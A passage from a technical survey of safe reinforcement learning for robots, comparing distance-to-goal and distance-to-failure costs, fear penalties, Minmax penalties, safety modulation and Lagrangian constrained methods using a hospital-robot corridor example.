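Engineers call this value the *cost-to-go*, where "cost" means the time, energy or another resource used to complete the task, not danger. In *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019), each step has a cost of 1, so the cost-to-go is the number of steps to the goal. This version also shrinks the safe set as a run proceeds, keeping only states from which the robot can still match its fastest time so far.

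Q takes the lowest recorded value, whereas the previous section averaged the labels. In the corridor, cell 3 would have a distance of 3 to the dock, and the fall that started from the same cell would not count. Taking the lowest value is justified if the model is exact and nothing is random, because the robot can then repeat the recorded actions and get the same result.

The same assumption makes the safety proof short. Suppose the controller has a valid plan now. After one step, it can drop the action it just took and add the action that the earlier run took from the plan's final state. This gives another valid plan, so the controller always has one. After one successful initial run, the robot stays within its constraints on every later run, and no run has a higher cost than the one before. In a simulated example, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run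 took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16.

Rosolia and Borrelli state that disturbances remove all of these guarantees, and later work has tried to restore them. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) replaces the recorded cost-to-go with a worst-case value. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) deals with nonlinear robots subject to random disturbances of limited size. It learns the value function from earlier successful runs, the first of which can come from a careful human or a slow but safe controller. It also fills the gaps between recorded states by taking their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. According to the 2016 paper, this step generally loses the guarantees for nonlinear systems, because a state between two safe ones may not have a safe route to the goal.

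Without such filling, a safe set leaves out many harmless states. *Data-Driven Multi-Modal Learning Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes the ideal safe set as an underestimate of the states from which the robot can finish its task. In the corridor, cells 1 and 2 would count as infinitely far from the dock because the only robot that visited them fell, even though a robot there could turn round. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) analyses a controller that relaxes the rule by accepting a plan if any future state in it is in the safe set. A safe state r steps ahead guarantees safety for r steps, during which the controller tries to find a later safe state.

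### The case for counting to a failure

Many tasks have no safe ending. A walking robot has to keep walking and a drone has to stay in the air, so the designer must choose which states count as "home", and a different choice would change every distance. Failure is much easier to define, because a tilt sensor can detect a fall and a contact sensor can detect a collision whatever the robot's task. The number of steps to failure also remains meaningful when the robot wanders, waits or changes its goal. These behaviours can increase the distance to home without being dangerous in themselves.

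The main weakness of this measure is that a program cannot count the steps to a failure that never happened. A hospital will not let its robots fall down the stairs just to collect labels, and a fleet that works well provides very few. Simulation is the usual remedy because failures there do no damage, and even the safe-return method depends on it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained their safety policies for two million simulated steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone, starting episodes from widely varied states. The labels are then only as accurate as the simulator. Alternatively, a designer can describe the unsafe states in advance. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) trains a network on safe examples from past runs and unsafe examples sampled from such a description. This requires no failures, but it works only if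 the designer can specify what counts as unsafe.

### Why one distance cannot replace the other

The choice between the two distances matters because neither can be calculated from the other, as four situations for the hospital robot show.

| Situation | Fewest steps to the dock | Fewest steps to a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Near a dock at the top of the stairs | 2 | 2 |
| Near a dock on a floor without stairs | 2 | ∞ |
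| Sliding towards the stairs, unable to stop | ∞ | 2 |
| Locked in a storeroom without stairs | ∞ | ∞ |

A state's distance to a safe ending does not determine its distance to an unsafe one. A robot two steps from its dock may be safe or in danger, and a robot that cannot fall may still be unable to reach its dock.

If every episode is certain to end in docking or a fall, the chance of docking is 1 minus the chance of falling, but the time to a fall does not determine the time to docking. Suppose that from each of two states the robot has a 20 per cent chance of falling after 3 steps. Otherwise it docks, after 2 steps from the first state and 20 from the second. At γ = 0.9, the discounted label for a fall averages 0.146 in both states, while the same label for docking averages 0.65 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

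The distances to a safe ending and to an unsafe one can shrink together. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, simulated a racing car on a slippery track, with a controller that built its safe set from completed laps. The lap time fell from 49.95 seconds on lap 3 to 25.50 seconds on lap 12. By lap 12 the car was drifting through corners with less grip in reserve, and the force on its rear tyres peaked at 89 per cent of what they could supply.

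### States with no way home

The distance to a safe ending is infinite in any state from which the agent cannot reach one. Rosolia and Borrelli's definition can include these states without difficulty because they record states in a table, which can store "infinite" like any other value. But a neural network is a continuous function, so it gives similar states similar predictions.

Predicting the return instead of the step count does not solve this, even though the return for an infinite distance is 0. Suppose the cart's last recoverable states are 30 steps from $N_0$, with a return of 74, and the states just beyond them have a return of 0. The network's output has to pass through every value in between. If it predicts 55 for a state slightly past the edge, the formula converts this into about 59 steps, which is below the switching threshold of 70. The goal policy would then keep control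 of a cart that can no longer recover. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues give this as the reason a step count alone is not enough.

Their solution adds a distance in space to the distance in time. A function h(s) measures how close the robot is to its limits: it is −1 in the middle of the permitted range, 0 at the edge and positive after a failure. For the cart, h takes the larger of the values for position and pole angle. A second set of networks predicts the highest value that h will reach if the safety policy takes over. Their training target is

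$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s')+\gamma\max\big(h(s'),\,R(s',a')\big),$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and R is the network's own prediction for them. The maximum matters because a sum could let many comfortable steps compensate for one fatal step. If the average of the worst 10 per cent of predictions is above −0.1, the program sets the number of steps home to the maximum length of an episode, and the safety policy takes control.

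Unlike the step count, h changes smoothly across the edge, so the network can represent it well. On both robots, the version with the fewest failures checked both h and the step count before choosing an action, but a version that relied on h alone performed very badly on the cart. The extra margin may explain part of the cart's lower success rate. The cart's goals lie up to 2.16 metres from the centre, where h reaches −0.1, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues report that the safety policy tends to keep the cart away from goals near the edge.

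Zang and colleagues also separate whether a safe ending can be reached from how long the route is. Their learned value function estimates the cost of finishing, and a separate penalty grows with the distance between the plan's last state and the safe set. The controller tries many penalty weights at once and picks the lowest-cost plan that ends inside the set. If no plan does, it picks the one with the smallest violation.

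### Reaching one set while avoiding another

A *reach-avoid* problem makes both endings part of the task: the agent must enter a goal set and must not enter an unsafe set on the way. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal set by a function g that is zero or negative inside it, and the unsafe set by a function h that is positive inside it. The value of a path $x_0, x_1, \dots$ is

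$$V(x_0)=\min_{T}\,\max\Big\{g(x_T),\ \max_{t\le T}h(x_t)\Big\}.$$

For each finishing time T, the outer maximum is the worse of two numbers, the distance from the goal at T and the closest approach to danger up to T. The minimum then gives the value for the best finishing time. V is zero or negative exactly when the path reaches the goal without having been unsafe. In the corridor, let g be the number of cells to the dock, and let h be 1 in the pit and −1 elsewhere. From cell 3, the docking path has the value 0, the cut-off path 2 and the falling path 3. No value is infinite, because g measures how near each path came to the dock rather than how long it took.

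V can also be computed one step at a time, which lets an agent learn it by bootstrapping:

$$V(x_t)=\max\big\{h(x_t),\ \min\{g(x_t),\,V(x_{t+1})\}\big\}.$$

This value does not distinguish a quick route from a slow one. To do so, the method of So and colleagues also minimises a total, such as the energy used before arrival. They add to the state a flag that records whether the robot has ever been unsafe and an allowance that each step reduces. The robot succeeds if it reaches the goal without ever having been unsafe and with an allowance of at least zero. The smallest starting allowance that permits this is the minimum total. If every step uses one unit, that allowance is the number of steps in the shortest safe route to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, their method reached the goal about as often as the best alternative, with totals up to 57 per cent lower than those of existing methods.

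The derivation assumes that actions have predictable results. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, allow for chance by requiring the agent to reach the target before any failure with probability at least p. They add a discount factor γ to the step-by-step equation and set the value V at the target to −M, for a positive constant M. A path that succeeds after T steps then has the value $-M\gamma^{T}$. They prove that when V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M.

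This bound becomes very loose over long distances. At γ = 0.99, it guarantees only a 37 per cent probability of arrival for a robot that is certain to arrive after 100 steps. Pan and colleagues correct for this by training another network on successful runs. It learns φ, the average of the discounted labels $\gamma^{n}$, where n is now the number of steps to the target. Dividing −V/M by φ largely removes the effect of distance, but gives an estimate rather than a proven bound. Runs cut off by a time limit provide no labels, so the slowest successes are missing and φ will tend to be too high. This error is on the cautious side, because a larger φ lowers the estimated probability.

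Pan and colleagues also tested whether a discounted count of steps to the target, with failures counted as zero, is enough to train an agent. With the same amount of training, a simulated hopping robot reached its target in 32 per cent of attempts using the count alone, and in 94 per cent when g also measured the robot's progress towards the target. For a running robot, the figures were 44 and 80 per cent. As with the cart, the step count worked better when combined with a distance in space.

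The required probability p also affects the robot's behaviour. With p = 0, the hopping robot barely moved, because standing still used the least energy. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 led to high success rates with moderate energy use, while values of 0.8 and above raised energy use sharply for little extra success.

A reach-avoid condition covers only the time up to arrival. A drone that reaches its target but cannot hover there has met the condition and may still crash a moment later. The condition protects the robot after arrival only if the robot can stay in the goal set, and methods based on distance to a safe ending handle this in different ways. Rosolia and Borrelli choose a goal state where the robot stays put when it does nothing. Zang and colleagues require a target set that the robot can stay inside despite disturbances. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues assume that a well-trained safety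 policy never leaves $N_0$.

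## Adding the learned cost to the reward

A prediction of danger is useful only if it affects what the robot does. The simplest way to achieve this is to subtract the prediction from the reward, so that the agent maximises the expected return of

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,\hat c(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat c$ is the learned cost of the state that the robot moves into and w is the penalty weight. The agent still has only one number to maximise, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used unchanged.

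The learned cost also penalises the agent before it fails. A robot penalised only for falling has to infer from its falls which earlier states are dangerous, whereas a learned cost lowers the reward as soon as the robot enters one of those states. If the network has learned to recognise stairs in general, it also assigns a cost to a staircase where no robot has fallen.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend the single reward on principle in *ROSARL*. They cite the "reward hypothesis" that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one number. Like the critics of constrained reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, they think costs are as hard to specify as rewards, and they conclude that designers should improve the reward instead.

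The weight w is hard to choose. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for docking and can either pass the stairs and dock after 50 steps or take a detour and dock after 70. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 60.5 points and the detour 49.5. If the learned cost is 0.02 on each of five steps beside the stairs, starting at step 20, the discounted costs add up to 0.08. Ignoring the small chance of an actual fall, the robot takes the detour only if w exceeds about 137. If docking earned 200 points, w would have to be twice as large.

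### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues, whose method of labelling danger states appeared earlier, wanted to solve a problem of forgetting. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

As the agent improves, it has fewer disasters, and the old ones eventually drop out of its replay buffer. The network then trains only on other states, and its low value estimates for the dangerous ones drift upwards until the agent tries them again. A larger penalty for disasters does not prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty too. An agent that stored its estimates in a table would not have this problem, since updating one entry does not change the others.

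Lipton and colleagues built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, where 1 is the top. Each turn, the player receives a reward equal to the current position, then moves 0.01 up or down, plus some random noise. The player dies if it goes past either end. The best policy is to climb and then turn back near the top. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it degraded to always moving up, and the player kept falling off.

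Their remedy is a penalty based on the fear model F, their network for predicting a catastrophe within k steps. Its permanent store of danger states keeps it from forgetting as the DQN does. The Q-learning target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r - \lambda & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where λ, the "fear factor", is the penalty weight. (The paper prints this target without γ.) The penalty starts at zero and grows linearly to its full size over a set number of steps, because large fear factors trained more stably when phased in. The target subtracts λ at every terminal state, which suits games where the only terminal state is death. For the hospital robot, the designer would have to exempt docking.

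In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary DQNs continued to die periodically. In Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents with a fear model did far better than those without one. Replaying past catastrophes more often to a DQN without a fear model brought no improvement.

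Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, with k = 5 and λ = 0.5, and treated each lost life as a catastrophe. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, the agent with fear scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, its score rose but its death rate stayed about the same. They suspect that the points it gained by losing lives outweighed the penalty. This is a risk for the whole approach, because a penalty discourages harm only if it exceeds the reward gained by causing that harm.

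A theorem in the paper limits how much task reward the agent can lose because of the fear model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The penalties then lower this policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The agent's new policy is optimal for the penalised reward, so it does at least as well on that measure, and removing the penalties can only raise its score. Its average task reward per step is therefore at most λε below the best possible.

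This is reassuring when the best policy stays far from danger. With λ = 40, however, the theorem guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5 per cent, because λε is then 1, the whole range of the reward. A hospital robot whose best route runs along the top of the stairs could easily have a higher ε. The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes. A second theorem covers errors in the fear model.

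### Fear learned from a few examples

Lipton and colleagues' agent has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to fear them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to avoid this requirement by giving the agent examples of catastrophes in advance. They do not cite the earlier work, but their method also subtracts a learned fear from the reward.

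A network with an external memory learned to distinguish 38 short recorded sequences in which three moves led towards a fatal ending from 38 in which the agent moved elsewhere. While the agent trained on the task, the network compared the agent's last three images with the stored examples, and the agent received a negative reward if the predicted danger exceeded a threshold. The test environment, Sidewalk, gives no penalty for dying and limits each episode to 150 steps.

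Without fear, episodes lasted 115 steps on average. They lasted 129 steps with a threshold of 0.25, 135 with 0.60 and 108 with 0.95, so the strictest definition of danger gave no protection. The agents almost never reached the goal. Their average task reward never exceeded 0.001, whereas an earlier method that started from an optimal policy reached 0.77.

A version that judged danger from a single image did worse than an agent with no fear penalty, with episodes of only 61 steps. Its penalty never dropped to zero and averaged about half a point per step. Since dying carried no penalty, the agent maximized its reward by ending the episode quickly.

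Intrinsic fear can create the same incentive even though it penalises death. Suppose the robot's duties keep it in places where F is 0.02, and it never falls. At γ = 0.99, its discounted penalties add up to 0.02λ/(1 − 0.99) = 2λ, but the penalty for deliberately falling down the stairs is only λ. Unless its task rewards make up the difference, the robot does better by falling. A designer can remove this incentive by making the penalty for a fall at least λ/(1 − γ), or 100λ here, which is the largest discounted total the fear penalties could reach if the robot kept going.

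### When a penalty guarantees safety

Engineers usually find a penalty by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) showed that under certain conditions a large enough penalty for failure is guaranteed to work. They divided states into *viable* ones, from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and the rest, which are doomed. A robot sliding towards the stairs may be doomed before it falls.

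They assume that actions have predictable results and that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps, whatever the robot does. Let p be the penalty for failure, and R the highest reward per step in a doomed state, taken as non-negative. The value of a doomed state is then at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T}.$$

The first term is the most reward the robot can collect before it fails, and the second is the smallest possible discounted penalty. Raising p lowers this value without limit. It does not lower the value of a viable state below what a safe policy earns there, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Above some finite p, entering a doomed state is therefore always a mistake and the best policy for the penalised reward is also the best safe policy, so in theory an even larger penalty does no harm.

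The required penalty grows exponentially with T. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, their formula gives these worst-case penalties:

| Discount factor γ | Longest time from doomed to failed, T | Penalty that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 steps | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 177 |
| 0.99 | 500 steps | 15,300 |
| 0.9 | 100 steps | 418,000 |

A short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty because discounting gives almost no weight to a failure 100 steps away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar argument but applies the penalty at every step after the failure, forever. For the second row, this approach requires a penalty of about 1.73 per step, for a discounted total of 173.

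Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one failure leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. This supports using a learned cost. If a model could identify when the robot becomes doomed, the designer could treat that moment as the failure. T would then be zero, and a penalty of about 2 would be enough in every row of the table.

A real learned cost is less precise and also applies to some viable states, such as those on a safe route near the stairs. The guarantee does not cover costs on viable states, which can change the best route. They can also raise the failure penalty needed to keep the agent safe, as Massiani and colleagues found with a simulated satellite. When the satellite earned a reward only at its target orbit, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When it instead lost reward for high speed and for using its thruster, wherever it was, the penalty had to be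 at least 136. Rewarding doomed states can also raise the penalty needed. A reward for being near the right height, whatever the speed, required a penalty of 111.

The proof also covers only a requirement of no failures, not a budget that allows some. It treats the value of each state as independent of the others, whereas a neural network that learns a very low value for one state may lower its neighbours' values too. Whether the guarantee holds with a neural network was left open. Massiani and colleagues also note that very large penalties can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

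A follow-up, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025), studied agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions, a technique called entropy regularisation. It showed that penalties can then approximate the constrained problem as closely as desired. In the experiments, these agents also coped better with disturbances, plausibly because they prefer states that leave them many safe actions.

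### The Minmax penalty

If actions have uncertain results, the robot may fail whatever it does. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. They look for a penalty that makes the best policy safe for any task rewards between known limits $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. There is no discounting, and every episode has to end.

Two properties of the environment determine the penalty. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps to a terminal state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the episode. The *controllability* C measures how much the robot's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in their probability of ending safely, over all starting states; C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Taken literally, this makes C zero whenever two different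 routes are equally safe, so only pairs that differ in safety should count. The reward for reaching an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

A less safe policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in task reward, but it raises the probability of the penalty by at least $C$ from some state. A penalty larger than $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D/C$ therefore outweighs the gain.

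Their smallest example has a safe goal two moves away and an unsafe state one move away, with a reward of −1 per move. If actions always work, D = 2 and C = 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2, which is exactly where the agent stops choosing the nearer, unsafe state. If each move instead has a 25 per cent chance of going wrong, so that the first may lead to the other state and the second may leave the agent where it is, C falls to 0.5 and the Minmax penalty doubles to −4.

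Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but their own example contradicts this. At the 25 per cent error rate, comparing the two actions' expected returns shows that any penalty larger than about 2.33 already makes the agent choose the safer one. The Minmax penalty is better understood as large enough for every task reward within the limits, though a particular task may need less.

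Calculating D and C exactly would require comparing every policy, so the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it record the lowest and highest values that it has estimated for any state, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and the lowest reward so far. Each time it reaches an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with

$$\min\{R_{\min},\ V_{\min}-V_{\max}\}.$$

This sets C to 1, which they consider correct if actions have predictable results. When actions are unreliable, accidents lower $V_{\min}$, and the penalty grows. The penalty can never shrink, because both records keep their most extreme values, so one bad estimate early in training has a permanent effect. The penalty can also cause its own growth, because the value of a state that always leads to failure approaches the penalty, which lowers $V_{\min}$ and increases the next penalty. The growth stops only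 when the agent learns to avoid such states.

They first tested the method in a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. As random actions became more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

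They then modified a Safety Gym task so that touching a hazard ended the episode. They compared TRPO, a standard algorithm, with the learned penalty against TRPO without it and against two constrained methods with a budget of zero. Over ten runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than any alternative but lowered the return. The alternatives had learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky paths.

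In the original version of the task, where the robot can cross a hazard and continue, the constrained methods had a budget of 25. The agent with the learned penalty was still safer during training, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The theory does not apply to this version, because the robot can incur the penalty many times in one episode. The evidence therefore supports the method mainly for failures that end the episode.

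*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the rule to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. The rule applies to any unsafe transition, works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The paper reports that agents learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. The method sets the size of the penalty automatically, but the agent still needs to be told which transitions are unsafe.

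### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight that depends on how much of the budget the agent is likely to use. They object that earlier penalty methods respond to the cost so far and ignore the cost still to come. Their safety critic predicts the future cost, and adding the cost already incurred gives an estimated total x for the episode. With a budget d and a constant b greater than 1, the weight is

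$$f(x) = \frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\left(1-b^{\,x-d}\right).$$

With b = 3 and a budget of 25, the weight is above 0.99 for an estimated total of 20, 0.67 for 24 and 0 for 25. It then falls steeply, to −2 for 26 and −26 for 28. The agent keeps almost its full reward until it is close to the budget, so the designer need not choose a penalty weight but must still set b. Zhang and Guo report a better overall balance of reward and safety than several established methods.

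The method loses some of the simplicity of using a single reward. When it updates the policy, it accounts for how each action changes the weight, which a standard algorithm does not do. The weight also depends on the cost so far, so the state must include that cost for the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Training also pulls the critic's predictions towards zero to avoid exaggerating future risk. This makes exploration easier but can hide an approaching violation.

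The formula handles a single budget, but *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that most real tasks have several constraints, which may conflict.

A more basic limitation is that the design assumes positive rewards. Suppose the hospital robot loses 0.1 points per step to encourage speed. Once its estimated total cost reaches 28, the weight of −26 turns this loss into a gain of 2.6 points per step, so the robot gains points by staying over budget. If the robot instead earns points only on docking, the weight has no effect beside the stairs, because the reward there is zero. Once over budget, it would lose points by docking, so it would score higher by never delivering the medicines.

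## Keeping the cost separate and limiting its total

With a single reward, the hospital robot avoided the stairs only if the penalty weight exceeded about 137, or twice that if docking earned twice as many points. Supporters of the constrained approach want the designer to state how much harm is acceptable and let training set the penalty weight.

A limit on harm, such as "at most one contact in a hundred trips", keeps its meaning when the hospital changes the reward, for example by doubling the points for docking or adding a bonus for saving battery. With a separate limit for each kind of harm, nobody has to decide how many bumped trolleys are as bad as one spilled medicine. Staff can also check the limit after deployment by counting contacts. Limiting a total suits some tasks better than judging single steps, and Gu and colleagues give robot motion planning and resource allocation as examples.

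### The Lagrangian method

The most common algorithm rewrites the constrained problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression as low as one likes. An over-budget policy therefore cannot be the best choice. If the policy is under budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward counts.

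Training approximates this by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost at every step.
2. Estimate the expected total cost $\hat J_c$, and train one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning update on $r-\lambda c$, keeping λ fixed.
4. Update the multiplier, with a step size η: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\big)$.

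The third step is the penalty method of the previous section. The difference is that the fourth step keeps adjusting the weight.

In the two-route example, let the discounted budget on the learned cost be 0.04. The short route past the stairs has a cost of 0.08 and the detour has none. If η is 250 and the robot adapts fully between updates, each update adds about 10 to λ while the robot takes the short route. After the fourteenth update, λ is above 137 and the robot switches to the detour. It is then 0.04 under budget, so the next update subtracts 10 and the robot returns to the short route. It alternates between the routes from then on. If docking earned 200 points, λ would climb to about 275 instead, without any change by the designer.

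Over many updates the average cost in this example matches the budget, but each individual policy costs either twice the budget or nothing. Real policies change more gradually, yet they also tend to swing around the limit. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, observed this in Safety Gym. (Whether one fixed λ could replace the adjustments is a question of duality, which comes later.)

### Constrained policy optimisation and PID control

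Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the budget at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the current policy $\pi_k$ and satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d .$$

The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with what the current policy would incur on average from there. Suppose the current cost is 30, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99. The new policy's actions must then have an average advantage of −0.05 or lower, because an average of −0.05 gives a predicted cost of 30 − 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 25. This prediction is reliable only for small changes of policy, so CPO also limits the size of each change.

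Another approach keeps the multiplier but adjusts it more quickly. Under the ordinary rule, λ is essentially a running sum of past violations, so it rises only after the agent has been over budget for a while and stays high after the problem has gone. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use the version

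$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_p\,e+I+K_d\,D\big).$$

Here e is the smoothed excess of the cost over the budget, I accumulates past excesses as before, and D is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ weight the first and last terms. D can raise λ when the cost is rising but still under budget.

### What a total of distances measures

These algorithms accept any cost, but the meaning of the budget depends on what the cost adds up to. With an indicator cost, the corridor path 3-2-1-0 has a total of 1, for one fall into the pit. With the discounted label $0.9^n$ as the cost, where n is the number of steps to the pit, the same path has a total of

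$$0.729+0.81+0.9+1=3.439 .$$

A longer path to the same fall has a higher total cost. The path 3-4-3-2-1-0 totals 4.69, and the total approaches 10 as the path gets longer. A robot that can no longer avoid the pit therefore lowers its total cost by falling in sooner.

A budget on this total still limits the chance of failure, at least in the ideal case. Suppose the network predicts exactly the average label for the current policy. The undiscounted total of its predictions then has the same expected value as the total of the labels. Every failure contributes between 1 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the label's discount factor, so

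$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(\text{failure})}{1-\gamma}.$$

A budget of 0.01 limits the failure rate to 1 per cent, but at γ = 0.9 the same budget might limit it to as little as 0.1 per cent, depending on how long the robot usually runs before it falls. The designer can then no longer tell the permitted failure rate from the budget alone, which was the main reason to use one.

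Distance to a safe ending is a much worse cost to add up. With the number of steps to the dock as the cost, the direct path 3-4-5-6 totals 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. The path 3-4-3-4-5-6 totals 11, although neither path goes closer to the pit than cell 3. The falling path has costs of 3, 4 and 5 before the robot reaches the pit, so it totals 12 if the program adds nothing for the fall itself. If the robot paces once more before docking, the total is 16, so any budget that allows this pacing also allows the fall. The total mostly measures how long the robot takes and how far away it started, and the reward already covers speed.

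### Charging near the pit, or charging for changes

One remedy is to assign a cost only to states within a threshold distance of the pit. If each step in the pit or within two cells of it has a cost of 1, both docking paths have a total cost of 0, the falling path has a total of 3, and a brief visit to cell 2 has a total of 1. The budget then limits time spent in or near the pit. This suits a hospital that wants to discourage near misses as well as falls, but the hospital must choose a threshold, and a long, harmless wait in cell 2 can still have a higher total cost than a fall.

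The other remedy charges for the change in distance. Let n(s) be the number of cells to the pit, and let each step cost $n(s_t)-n(s_{t+1})$. When the program adds up an episode, every distance in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(n(s_t)-n(s_{t+1})\big)=n(s_0)-n(s_T).$$

The total cost depends only on the first and last states. Starting from cell 3, a fall totals 3 and a docking totals −3, whatever route the robot takes. Since costs can now be negative, safe episodes can offset failures. A policy that falls half the time and docks the other half averages zero and so satisfies a budget of zero. If the robot always ends in the pit or at the dock and falls with probability p, its expected total is −3 + 6p. Limiting falls to 1 per cent therefore requires a budget of −2.94.

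A better version makes each step's cost the change in predicted danger, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where V(s) is the network's estimate, fixed at 1 in the pit and 0 at the dock. If the robot starts in cell 3, where V is 0.2, its costs total 0.8 if it falls and −0.2 if it docks. Adding the starting value of 0.2 to the first step's cost restores totals of 1 and 0, so a budget of 0.01 again means a 1 per cent failure rate. The robot still receives a warning as it approaches the pit. Gelo and colleagues' redistributed cost, described earlier, works on the same principle. Errors in V at intermediate states cancel out, but if a time limit cuts a path off, the total depends on the estimate at the last state, and any error in that estimate remains. In a discounted problem, the step cost must be $\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ for the intermediate errors to cancel.

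He and colleagues tested a one-sided version that charges for steps towards a hazard but gives no credit for steps away:

$$c(s_t)=\max\big(d(s_{t-1})-d(s_t),\,0\big),$$

where d(s) is the distance in space to the nearest hazard. This cost is never negative, but its total again depends on the route. In the corridor, a robot that moves from cell 4 back to cell 3 three times pays as much as one that falls from cell 3. In Safety Gym, CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations with this cost but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian method combined with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward. He and colleagues tried other hand-designed costs too, and none achieved both aims. They conclude that a cost that works with one algorithm can be harmful with another.

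### Costs learned from verdicts on episodes

Chirra and colleagues' algorithm, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), learns a cost from stretches of behaviour that an evaluator marks safe or unsafe, rather than from counting steps. PPO-Lagrangian limits the total of the learned cost. To save the evaluator's time, the program groups similar states and sends the evaluator only episodes with enough states from groups not yet seen. In their comparison, this took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than choosing 2,000 episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

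In 7 of 11 tasks, the average of six RLSF runs came within about 80 per cent of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost. In Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach targets among hazards, RLSF had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, with a cost budget of 40. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2.

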